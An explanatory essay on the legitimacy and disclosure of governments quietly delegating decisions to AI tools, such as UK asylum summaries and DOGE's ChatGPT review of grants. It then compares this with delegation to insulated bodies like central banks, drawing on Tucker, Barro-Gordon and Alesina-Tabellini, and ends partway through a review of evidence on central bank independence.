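# Legitimacy and disclosure when governments quietly delegate decisions to AI systems

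## How governments delegate decisions to AI, and how it can stay hidden

Governments make very large numbers of decisions about people, such as who receives a disability payment and whose asylum claim succeeds. Traditionally, an official read the file and applied a rule to it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of both, and the person concerned often has no easy way to find out.

Delegation is much older than AI. *Delegation* means giving another person, body or system the power to make a decision, or to settle it in practice. The party that delegates is the *principal*, and the one that carries out the task is the *agent*. Democracies delegate in a chain, from voters to a legislature, then to ministers, agencies and individual officers. Parliaments sometimes deliberately give up some control, as when they let a central bank set interest rates. An AI system adds a link at the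 end of the chain, and an office manager with a software licence can add it without anyone further up having decided to.

The words "or to settle it in practice" matter most with AI, because an officer can hold the legal power to decide while a machine's output determines the result. That officer is a *nominal human*, someone who formally makes a decision that an AI system has settled in practice. *Undisclosed delegation* is the use of an AI system to settle a decision without telling the legislature, the public or the person affected.

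### The jobs an AI system can do in a decision

Governments seem to delegate the least when they use AI to score or rank cases. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a machine-learning system combines administrative records into risk scores for child welfare screening. People still decide what to do about each family, but a ranking affects which cases get their attention, and a case at the bottom of a long queue may get little.

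A system can also summarise the file. The UK Home Office has two tools for asylum cases, both built on a large language model from OpenAI. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about country policy. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, the policy tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool to all caseworkers from April 2026. In the Home Office's own pilot, staff removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were too inaccurate or incomplete. The department told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate the records, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

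The next tasks governments delegate to AI are recommending an outcome and drafting the reasons for it. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wanted to cancel grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had already awarded. They asked ChatGPT to say in fewer than 120 characters whether each grant fell under diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). CBS News reported that the staff acknowledged they did not examine the applications, and that they also used ChatGPT to help produce rationales for the cancellations.

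Finally, a system can act without a person approving each decision. Los Angeles and New York have AI-enabled systems that continuously adjust traffic signals this way.

These jobs can be ranked only roughly by risk, from summaries at the low end to automatic decisions at the high end. Suppose a summary leaves out the one passage in an asylum interview that describes torture. If the caseworker reads only the summary, the omission may well settle the case, however carefully the caseworker considers the rest. Even a blunt recommendation to refuse might have almost no effect if an officer checks it against the whole file. The Home Office can therefore be right that caseworkers decide, and its critics can still be right to worry. The dispute depends on how often caseworkers go back to the transcript.

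Santoro, by contrast, thinks that a human reviewer did preserve accountability for older tools that flagged, summarised or ranked, and that the trouble starts with "agentic" systems, which carry out continuing processes and set their own intermediate goals. The asylum example suggests that he overestimates how well human review preserved accountability for the older tools. His main example of agentic systems is a hypothetical city, and he acknowledges that public administration has not fully adopted such integrated systems.

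### Design choices that work as policy

Santoro is more convincing when he argues that discretion moves "upstream", into the design of the system, where a reviewer at the end of the process cannot see it. Jacobs and Mulligan (2022) had already made this point about simpler tools in *The Hidden Governance in AI*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. They argued that choices about training data, model design, thresholds and interfaces can set policy, and that agencies often buy systems with these choices already made, through a procurement process in which the public has no say.

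Moving a threshold in an AI system can change how a government handles claims without a legislative vote or any change to the legal test. Suppose a disability benefit receives 100,000 claims a year. A system scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how well it seems to meet the legal test, and recommends refusing every claim that scores below a cut-off. If scores are spread evenly, a cut-off of 40 produces 40,000 recommendations of refusal a year. Raising the cut-off to 45 produces 45,000, so 5,000 more people a year start from a recommendation of refusal.

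There is also no technically correct cut-off. Raising it prevents some payments to people who don't qualify, but also turns away more people who do. Whoever sets it is making a political decision about how many wrongful refusals the country should accept to avoid one wrongful payment. Training data can have a similar effect, even less visibly. If the system learned from decisions that officers made during a harsh period, its scores will tend to be harsh too.

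A screen that shows the recommendation first, with the medical evidence three clicks away, also encourages the officer to agree. People are already inclined to do so because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should override it. Jacobs and Mulligan call the result "decision displacement", although the agency bought the tool for decision support.

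### How much the system settles, and who knows

Any government use of AI therefore raises two separate questions: how much of the decision the system determines, and who knows about it. The second question covers several audiences, because a legislature can authorise a system that claimants never hear of, and an agency can publish a technical description that no claimant or legislator reads.

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims a disability benefit. An AI system processes her form and medical reports and recommends refusal. An officer approves the recommendation, and the letter she receives says, "I have considered your claim." He approves 200 files in a 7.5-hour working day, an average of two minutes and 15 seconds each, including the time it takes to open the file.

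This case has four versions. When the officer handles 200 files a day, he can do little more than sign them. In the versions with real review, he reads the evidence himself, spends about half an hour on each file and finishes 15 a day.

| Version | What happens to the claim | Who knows about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared advice | The AI system recommends refusal; the officer reads the evidence and decides | The legislature, the public and the claimant, whose letter mentions the AI system |
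| Authorised automation | The AI system decides, under a statute that openly permits it | The legislature, the public and the claimant, whose letter names the system as the decider |
| Undeclared advice | The AI system recommends refusal; the officer reads the evidence and decides | Only the agency |
| Undeclared signature | The AI system recommends refusal; the officer signs, 200 times a day | Only the agency |

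In authorised automation the system decides everything and everyone knows, whereas in undeclared advice it may decide very little and nobody outside the agency knows. With undeclared advice the officer still makes the decision, so the agency is concealing an influence on him rather than a delegation. If his letter says "I have considered your claim", that is true but incomplete. In the undeclared signature the same sentence is close to false. The letters are identical, so the woman cannot tell which of the two she has received.

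An agency can also slide from one version to another without anyone choosing it. Declared advice needs a lot of officers if each one reviews 15 files a day. If the agency cuts staff while the number of claims stays the same, officers have less than the original half-hour for each file, but the published description of the system stays accurate on paper. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas was talking about IT work in which the software had tightly limited permissions, but the arithmetic is much the same for benefit claims, where a mistake costs a claimant her income.

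### What it would mean for the decision to be legitimate

People who call one of these versions illegitimate may mean that it lacks *normative legitimacy*, where the body making a decision has the right to make it and people should accept it, or *perceived legitimacy*, where people believe the body has that right. The two can differ, as they do with the undeclared signature. A claimant who trusts her letter may accept the refusal as properly made and report in a survey that she is satisfied, but her answer can't establish whether the agency had the right to refuse her in that way.

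Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. *Input* legitimacy comes from participation, meaning that the people subject to a decision, or their representatives, had a say in who makes it and under what rules. *Throughput* legitimacy comes from the process, for instance whether someone weighed the evidence and whether the stated reasons are the real ones. *Output* legitimacy comes from results, which for a disability benefit means paying the right people promptly.

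Authorised automation has a strong claim to input legitimacy because a legislature voted for it. Its throughput legitimacy depends on details that are not in the table, such as whether claimants can get reasons for a decision and appeal it. With undeclared advice, the office follows a decent process but hides part of it from everyone else. The versions may differ little in output legitimacy. If the AI system is accurate, the right people could be paid as often under the undeclared signature as under declared advice, and more quickly. Any remaining objection to the undeclared signature would then have to be about something other than its results.

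*Accountability* is a narrower idea than legitimacy. A decision-maker is accountable when somebody can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences. In the undeclared signature case, the claimant can demand an explanation from the officer, but the officer can explain little because he did not do the reasoning.

### How the use stays out of sight

The humanities grants show how an official's signature can hide AI's part in a decision. The endowment's chairperson signed the termination notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, and they went out in early April 2025. ChatGPT's part in the process became public only because grantees and their organisations sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) counted more than 1,400 terminated grants worth over $100 million.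 She declared the terminations unlawful in May 2026 and found that the DOGE staff had lacked the authority to make them, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

The court found that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority" over the terminations, in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog. People chose the target and acted on the AI's answers, so this is not a clean case of a machine deciding. But the officials who decided had not read the applications, and someone else signed the notice. A grantee who received it could not have known either fact.

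Sometimes an agency conceals an AI system without signing anything, by leaving it out of what it tells people. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell asylum claimants when AI has summarised their case, and that neither asylum tool appears in the UK's *public register*, the published list of automated systems that public bodies use. The group is campaigning for the Home Office to suspend the tools, but it based its findings on ministers' written answers and letters and on replies to freedom of information requests.

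General-purpose chatbots are even harder to trace, because an official can use one without any project, contract or announcement that mentions the decision. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts for its project *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements might be literally true if those hours count as private. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how they could, and it is surely right, because a minister brings those thoughts to his work. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that a minister had asked ChatGPT, including one about which podcasts to appear on. The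 government then rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

When a government doesn't disclose whether it used AI, outsiders can only infer it. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked backwards to a formula that would produce the rates, and noticed that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the example extreme and unprovable. That will probably not change unless someone involved describes how the administration arrived at the rates.

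### How much governments use AI

The best count comes from the United States, where agencies must report their uses of AI. The 2025 inventory, which the White House budget office completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

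Reported federal AI uses grew 69% from their 2024 total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). This figure is better than the 105% also in circulation because it starts from the 2,133 uses that FedScoop reported in the final 2024 inventory, while the higher one starts from 1,757. Clearer reporting rules and more agencies taking part explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, followed 11 agencies and found that their total rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

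Most entries don't involve deciding anyone's case. Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 as "high-impact", which under the current rules means that the output is the "principal basis" for an outcome. The previous test was wider and included systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of the downgrades may be correct, but the classification depends on the agency's own view of how much its system decides. An agency where a human has only a nominal role can sincerely say that the human is the basis for the decision.

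The inventory also has gaps. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and Brookings notes that the count omits AI that agencies deployed through DOGE. The ChatGPT review of humanities grants is one of the omitted uses.

Britain has no comparable total. A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Government Departments*, 2026). The UK register held 125 records in the spring of 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Everyday use is clearly much wider than that. Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* (2026) reported that 27% of respondents to the civil service's autumn 2025 staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. In April 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) told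 Parliament that approved tools such as Microsoft's Copilot support its officials "across the breadth of their work". Even a complete register of tools would not show which decisions officials used them for.

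## Why elected governments hand power to insulated experts

Democracies have mostly been open about giving important decisions to experts whom voters cannot remove. The standard example is the central bank, which is an *insulated body*, a public agency that the law shields from day-to-day political direction. The legislature sets a goal by law, usually stable prices, and a committee of appointed officials then sets interest rates. Committee members serve long fixed terms, ministers can dismiss them only for serious misconduct, and parliament has little or no control over the bank's spending.

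Governments give up a lot of power when they delegate decisions to insulated experts. *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (van ’t Klooster, 2020) cites an estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the US central bank's target interest rate cuts industrial production by 4.3% over two years. Economists and political theorists point to expertise, credible commitment and blame to explain why politicians give up this power even though they fight elections over the economy. These explanations do not always give citizens a reason to accept the delegation.

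### Expertise

The obvious explanation is that central bankers know more than politicians. A change in interest rates works slowly and through many channels. In the estimate above, prices did not move for two years and then fell gradually to 6% below where they would otherwise have been. A legislator can't easily tell from this year's inflation figures whether the last decision was a good one.

Paul Tucker spent 30 years at the Bank of England and then wrote *Unelected Power* (2018), a book on when democracies may delegate to insulated bodies. He thinks expertise is necessary but doesn't justify insulation. He argued in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that expert bodies could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. Governments already do something like this in foreign policy, where diplomats and generals advise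 and ministers decide. Expertise is therefore a reason for a finance minister to employ economists, but not for the law to stop her from overruling them.

Defenders of independence can reply, as van ’t Klooster explains, that evidence about the economy is often inconclusive, and that experts find it hard to summarise such evidence without making a value judgement. An adviser who writes that inflation will probably come down by itself has already decided how much risk of being wrong is acceptable. If the minister can't check that claim, the advice may well settle the decision. This blurs Tucker's line between advising and deciding, but it is a weak argument for insulation, because a minister who distrusts the advice can ask for a second opinion, or ignore it and answer to the voters. Insulation takes those options away from her, so it needs some other justification.

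### Credible commitment

Tucker's own justification is *credible commitment*, a promise about future policy that people believe because the promiser cannot easily break it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the underlying problem in 1977, and Barro and Gordon applied it to inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). The following example illustrates the argument with invented numbers.

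Suppose that each percentage point of inflation above what people expected is worth 4 points to the country, because it lowers real wages and firms hire more workers. Inflation also does harm, whether or not people expected it, equal to half the square of the inflation rate. Inflation of 4% therefore does 8 points of harm.

The government promises zero inflation. Workers and employers believe it and sign wage contracts for the year that make no allowance for rising prices. Once they have signed, letting inflation rise to 1% looks worthwhile to the government, because it brings a gain of 4 and harm of only 0.5. Each further percentage point brings the same gain but more harm than the one before. Beyond 4%, the added harm exceeds the added gain. At 4%, the country's total gain is 16 and its total harm is 8.

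Workers can make the same calculation, so the next year they expect 4% inflation and write it into their contracts. The government could still keep inflation at zero, but wages would then be too high for the price level and firms would lay people off. That would do 16 points of harm to avoid 8. So the government allows 4% inflation, nobody gains a job from it, and the country ends up 8 points worse off than if the government had kept its promise.

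| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Effect of the surprise | Harm from inflation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0% | 4% | +16 | −8 | +8 |
| People expect 4% and the government delivers it | 4% | 4% | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| People expect 4% and the government delivers zero | 4% | 0% | −16 | 0 | −16 |

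A government can't keep getting the attractive outcome in the second row once people understand its incentives. Everyone here is honest and sensible. The government wants what is best for the country at every step, but the country would do better if the government could not act on that wish after workers had signed their contracts. Barro's *Rules versus Discretion* points out that an enforced rule lowers average inflation without reducing the average surprise, which was already zero.

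Reputation also gives a government some reason to keep its promises, because a government that expects to make promises for many years loses something when people stop believing it. Barro and Gordon found that inflation then ends up between the level under the ideal rule and the level under full discretion, and closer to the latter when the policymaker cares little about the future. A politician eight months from an election probably cares less about inflation in five years' time than an official with a long fixed term does.

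The choice of official also matters. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that society can gain from an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example above, a banker who counted the harm from inflation double would stop at 2%. People would come to expect 2%, and the country would lose 2 points a year instead of 8. This works only if the government can't overrule the banker once the contracts are in place. Advice could replace insulation when the only issue was expertise, but it can't here, because a minister advised to choose 2% could still choose 4%.

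The commitment theory is doubtful as a history of central bank independence. Phenomenal World's *Legitimacy Gap* (2021) traces that independence back to Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, who wrote in 1921 that "autonomy and freedom from political control are desirable" for central banks. He wrote this 56 years before Kydland and Prescott's work on commitment, as labour movements grew and more Europeans gained the vote. His American ally Benjamin Strong, who ran the New York Federal Reserve, told a Japanese colleague that he dreaded politicians' "blunders in economic matters". Both men wanted distance from governments that had just become more democratic. The theory could still justify independence, even though it came later, but the existence of independent central banks is poor evidence for it. Whether they have lowered inflation is a separate, empirical question.

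### Blame, and who would do the job better

Politicians may also delegate a task because it could go wrong. The political scientist Morris Fiorina suggested in 1977 that legislators hand matters to agencies so that they can blame the agencies for failures and claim credit for successes. The economists Alesina and Tabellini (2004) derive this result formally in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* and add that a politician who gives a task away also gives up any campaign contributions or bribes that come with it. Politicians should therefore be most eager to delegate risky tasks that bring them little of this money. Monetary policy fits quite well, since politicians often blame the central bank for a downturn. Experiments can test how much of the blame moves with a task, but even if all of it does, that gives citizens no reason to approve of the delegation.

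Most of Alesina and Tabellini's paper is about what citizens should want. They assume that a policymaker's results depend on talent and effort. With luck added, the outcome *y* is

$$y = \theta + \varepsilon + a$$

where $\theta$ is talent, $\varepsilon$ is noise, meaning good or bad luck, and $a$ is effort. The public sees only the outcome. Policymakers choose their effort before they know how talented they are. Perhaps surprisingly, bureaucrats are no more talented than politicians in this model. The two differ only in what they are after.

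The bureaucrat wants to look able, because a good reputation leads to promotion or a better job elsewhere. Observers look at the outcome, subtract the effort they expected, and credit some of the remainder to talent. The share they credit is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ measures how much talent varies from person to person and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ how much luck varies. When talent varies far more than luck, $\varphi$ is close to 1 and a good result is convincing evidence of ability. One more unit of effort raises the bureaucrat's apparent talent by $\varphi$, so he works until the cost of a little more effort reaches $\varphi$. He fools nobody, since observers expected exactly this much effort. But if he slacked off, he would look less able than he is.

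The politician wants to win the next election. Voters keep him if the outcome beats a threshold, which is what they would expect from an average replacement. Extra effort helps him only if the result would otherwise have fallen just short, so he works until the cost of a little more effort reaches

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

This is the height at the centre of the bell curve for talent and luck combined. When the spread is wide, the curve is flat and close results are rare.

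If effort costs $a^2/2$, each policymaker's effort simply equals the expression given for him. With $\sigma_\varepsilon = 1$, the results are:

| Spread of talent ($\sigma_\theta$) | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

So the ranking flips. Setting interest rates is presumably like the top row, because people differ a lot in how well they can do it. Chasing up a delayed flood barrier is more like the bottom row, where most people could do the job and the result depends on whether they make the effort. In the published version of the paper, Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats are preferable for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when the public is very unsure of the policymaker's ability.

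The exact numbers matter little because they depend on the assumption that winning office is worth 1 to the politician, on the same scale on which the bureaucrat values his reputation. If office were worth 2, the politician's effort in the top row would be 0.56, more than the bureaucrat's. The direction of the result is more robust. As talent varies more, the bureaucrat works harder and the politician works less hard. Both fall short of the effort citizens would want, which is 1 in this example, and the bureaucrat would reach it only if luck played no part.

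In the 2004 paper, politicians are also the better choice when the public's preferences may change and flexibility is valuable. Its example is American foreign policy, where preferences shifted sharply after September 11, 2001, and a mandate written that August would soon have been out of date. Monetary policy is different because most people want low inflation year after year.

### What politicians keep for themselves

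Alesina and Tabellini's model gives no clear answer on whether politicians or bureaucrats should control redistribution. Suppose a government has 90 to share among three equally large groups of voters, and a politician needs the support of two groups to win. He can promise 45 each to two groups and nothing to the third, though people who didn't yet know which group they would belong to would probably prefer 30 each. A bureaucrat has no election to win, so he has no reason to favor a majority. But somebody has to tell him what a fair split is, because wanting to look competent won't help him work it out. The best arrangement therefore depends on how citizens can instruct him. The politician prefers to keep control of redistribution because he can use it to build a winning coalition.

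Credible commitment is a problem far beyond monetary policy. A government that promises low taxes on new factories, for example, will be tempted to raise them once the factories are built. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed letting an independent agency set some parts of tax policy. Governments have not taken up the idea, and Alesina and Tabellini's explanation is that doing so would lose politicians votes.

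Tucker puts the limit on delegation in nearly the same place for a more principled reason. In his Regulatory Review essay, he concedes that commitment problems occur throughout government, so commitment alone would justify delegating almost everything. He thinks the public does not want insulated bodies to make big choices about distribution or basic values. Both the selfish and the principled explanations predict that elected politicians will set taxes, so the fact that they do so everywhere can't show which explanation is right.

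### Tucker's conditions

*Unelected Power* turns these arguments into a test. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a discussion of the book by two economists, reprints it in full. Tucker would allow a legislature to insulate a body from both elected branches only after wide public debate, and only if seven conditions hold. In plain words, they are:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
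2. The goal concerns a major cost to society, and people's preferences about it are reasonably stable.
3. Elected governments have trouble committing to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the tools to work, and experts outside the body can judge how it uses them.
5. The body will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or about who holds political power.
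6. The legislature's committees are able to oversee the body's work and, separately, to check whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can give officials enough prestige for pursuing the goal that they will not want to lose it.

Tucker puts public debate before delegation because he sees an insulated body as a way for the people to commit themselves to something, which they can hardly do without hearing about it. He also doubts that anyone can separate politics from administration in the abstract. The boundary between them is itself a political question, so politicians have to debate it in public before they delegate the power.

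The seventh condition matters because an official who can't lose an election needs some other reason to stick to the goal. Tucker relies on the official's reputation, much as Alesina and Tabellini do. Reputation works only if outsiders can tell whether the official has succeeded, so the seventh condition depends on the first. A vague goal acts rather like noise, or luck, in Alesina and Tabellini's model. If talent has a spread of 1 and the spread of luck rises from 1 to 3, the bureaucrat's effort falls from 0.50 to 0.10, while the politician's falls from 0.28 to 0.13. So if the goal is vague enough, the insulated official may do worse than the politician he replaced.

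Tucker adds five design precepts for any body that passes the test. Legislators should set out its purpose, powers and limits. They should say who will exercise the powers and by what procedure. The body should publish the principles that will guide its discretion. It should also publish enough information for legislators to judge its work and the design of the arrangement. Finally, there should be a procedure, set in advance, for disasters that take the body to the limits of its powers.

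Many of the details guard against concentrated or hidden power. A committee makes the decisions, and each member has one vote. Members serve long, staggered terms so that no single politician can fill the committee with allies. The body can't create criminal offences or impose ruinous fines. Politicians can override it only if the statute gives them that right, and they must do so openly. Even in a disaster, nobody may suspend the body's independence in practice without a formal legal measure that the legislature and the public can see.

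Many existing agencies fail. Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency in July 2008 to oversee the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and gave it a single head with strong job security and a budget that did not need congressional approval. The agency was supposed to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect financial stability. But lending to more people with little savings increases risk, so its head had to decide, in effect, who could get a mortgage. A review of Tucker's book in The American Interest objected that Congress had only moved this conflict elsewhere.

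Tucker reached a similar verdict on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because its goals were vague and a single official held too much power. He thought the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, was rightly less insulated because it has to trade off competing values.

The Federal Reserve doesn't fully meet the conditions either. Money and Banking notes that its mandate contains several goals without ranking them, and that Congress has never said how much financial instability it will tolerate. The two economists still support the Fed's independence because they find the commitment argument compelling. According to The American Interest, Tucker admits that legislatures almost never specify goals clearly, and he means the conditions as a guide for politicians who are going to delegate anyway. That is sensible advice, but it makes the list less useful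 as a test of legitimacy, because the list contains no rule for deciding whether an agency that meets five of the seven conditions is legitimate.

### Monetary policy also redistributes

The fifth condition is especially awkward for central banks. Higher interest rates reward savers at the expense of people in debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, defenders of independence could reasonably answer that interest rates affect the economy by so many routes that no clear pattern of winners and losers emerges. Then central banks began to buy financial assets on a huge scale. Van 't Klooster reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) had spent €2.6 trillion by December 2018, mostly on government bonds. Such purchases raise the price of financial assets, which belong disproportionately to the richest 5% of households. The programme also included corporate bonds from the airline Ryanair, the luxury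 firm LVMH and a controversial gambling company. National central banks bought heavily from oil and gas companies in Spain and Italy and from carmakers in Germany, but nothing from sustainable energy companies.

Dietsch (2019) argues in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* that if insulated bodies may not make distributional choices, governments would have to end central bank independence, because monetary policy now has large distributive effects. He thinks that would be just as undesirable as leaving those effects unchecked, so he looks for institutional arrangements in between.

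One reply is that Tucker rules out big distributional choices, not all distributional effects. A committee that raises rates to bring down inflation hurts borrowers, but the legislature accepted that harm when it set the goal. For riskier operations, Tucker proposes a "Fiscal Carve-Out", a set of rules that legislators agree on in calm times. The rules would specify which assets the bank may buy or lend against, when it must consult elected politicians, and how it reports and covers its losses.

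The distinction between effects and choices works well for interest rates but badly for corporate bonds, because someone has to choose whose bonds to buy, such as an airline's or a wind farm's. Buying some of everything on the market is also a choice. But a legislature could make that choice in advance, so the objection applies more to what the ECB bought, and the loose rules it followed, than to insulated central banks in general.

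### How much a mandate settles

Van 't Klooster shows that central banks' mandates frequently leave the goal open, though central bankers often say that the mandate fixes it and they only choose the means. Japan's law requires "price stability" but doesn't define it. Under the European treaties, the ECB's first objective is price stability and its second is to support the Union's general objectives, which in theory include peace and linguistic diversity. The ECB set its own inflation target of below 2% in a 1998 press release and changed it to below but close to 2% in 2003.

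Even a clear target can leave officials with a large decision to make. After the Brexit vote the pound fell, and the Bank of England expected inflation to go above its target. It could have raised interest rates, but it accepted the higher inflation, arguing that raising rates would put 250,000 more people out of work. Reasonable people could have chosen either option, and the unelected officials who decided were making a political choice in the ordinary sense.

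The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that a central bank answerable only to its own discretion had no place in American life. Van 't Klooster thinks this goes too far. He argues that a ban on leaving political choices to unelected officials would also abolish competition authorities and stop generals from running a war. It would also take an option away from voters, because an elected government could no longer delegate even if it had won the argument for doing so. In his view, the government should instead have to justify its decision to delegate by showing that better monetary policy makes up for the loss of *economic sovereignty*, meaning elected governments' power to achieve their own economic aims.

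He argues that today's central banks fail this test, whatever one thinks of the case before 2008. They have more tools and goals, and need a wider range of skills and outlooks than they recruit. Among board members at 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000, 47% had never held a job outside finance or bureaucracy. Central bankers who worry about inequality also have to present their arguments in terms of price stability, because that is what the mandate allows. Their published reasons may then differ from their actual ones, which damages throughput legitimacy even if the decision was good.

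Tucker and van ’t Klooster disagree less than they appear to, since both want elected politicians to settle the big political questions. Tucker would mostly narrow the central bank's job until it fits a clear mandate. Van ’t Klooster would let elected governments decide whether to extend the mandate, take more say over the bank's tools or change who sits on its boards.

### Renewing the delegation

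Downey (2022), in *Democratic Central Banking*, objects to "guardrails and compliance", an arrangement that both approaches could leave in place. The legislature sets limits in advance and afterwards checks that the bank stayed inside them. Downey accepts that the bank will always have discretion, since no legislature can foresee everything, but she denies that discretion has to mean autonomy. A legislature can let officials use their judgement and still stay in charge if it regularly reviews what they do and redirects them. Downey calls this *iterative governance*. In her dissertation, *Democratizing Money* (2021), she proposes that Congress renew the Federal Reserve's charter at regular intervals and issue guidance each year on where credit should go, much as it passes annual budgets.

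Downey is also sceptical of transparency as a solution. In 2019 the Federal Reserve started a programme of public events where officials collected views from communities and academics, and it later changed its approach to monetary policy. It did not invite Congress to take part, although only Congress can make it act differently. Downey concludes that democracy is about "empowering the people, not explaining things to them". She is right that an agency can explain itself well and still be outside anyone's control. But legislators can't redirect an agency without knowing what it is doing, so her own proposal also requires agencies to explain a good deal.

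Hughes, in *Banking on Democracy*, a review of Downey's later book, replies that Congress is more active than she suggests. Since 1980, for example, it has changed which banks the Federal Reserve regulates, how it supervises them and to whom it may lend. Hughes also thinks that constant intervention would take too much time and sacrifice too much effectiveness, and asks whether Congress would next choose which antitrust suits the government brings. His list shows that Congress can redirect the Federal Reserve when it wants to, but not that Congress reconsiders the bank's goals on a regular schedule, which is what Downey is asking for.

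The harder problem for Downey is credible commitment. If Congress can rewrite the bank's instructions every year, the workers in the inflation example will have to guess what next year's Congress will want, and they may go back to expecting 4%. Renewing a charter every 20 years would probably do little damage of this kind. Annual credit guidance is riskier. It need not change the inflation goal, but a Congress that wants cheap mortgages before an election may be tempted to change it. Downey is less troubled by this because, according to the publisher's summary of her book *Our Money*, she also disputes the economic case for independence. The harm her reforms would do therefore depends partly on how much independence has helped.

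Regular renewal of delegated power has much smaller drawbacks where nobody relies on a promise about future policy. In *Delegation and Time*, which covers US federal agencies in general, Adler and Walker observe that most critics worry about how much power Congress hands over, and too few about what happens as the delegation ages. An agency can end up applying an old statute to problems that the legislators who passed it never considered, and that current legislators never voted to let it handle. For a food safety inspectorate, a renewal vote every ten years would take up some of the legislature's time but would not raise inflation expectations.

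## What the record of insulated bodies shows

Economists have compared central banks for more than 30 years, and pollsters have often asked people how much they trust these banks. Nearly all of this evidence concerns bodies that a legislature or a treaty created openly, with published powers and named officials. It can help show whether open delegation works and whether people accept it, but it is only indirect evidence about undisclosed delegation, because researchers can't compare arrangements they don't know exist.

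### Independence and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, is the best-known comparison, which scored the central banks of 16 rich countries for independence and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3% a year, while New Zealand and Spain had the least independent banks and inflation of about 8%. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment. The theory of credible commitment predicts roughly this pattern.

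If independence explained the whole gap, it would lower annual inflation by about five percentage points. The true effect is presumably smaller. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might well have insisted on stable prices whoever set interest rates, and on an independent bank as well. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), the economist Adam Posen argued that financial firms, which tend to oppose inflation, secured both low inflation and an independent central bank where they had enough political influence.

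The law is also a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti covered 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). In the industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In the developing countries it didn't, but inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often. Argentina's governors lasted about a year on average. A governor who expects to be out by next spring has little independence, whatever the statute promises. (Causation could run the other way here too, since governments also sack governors because inflation is high.)

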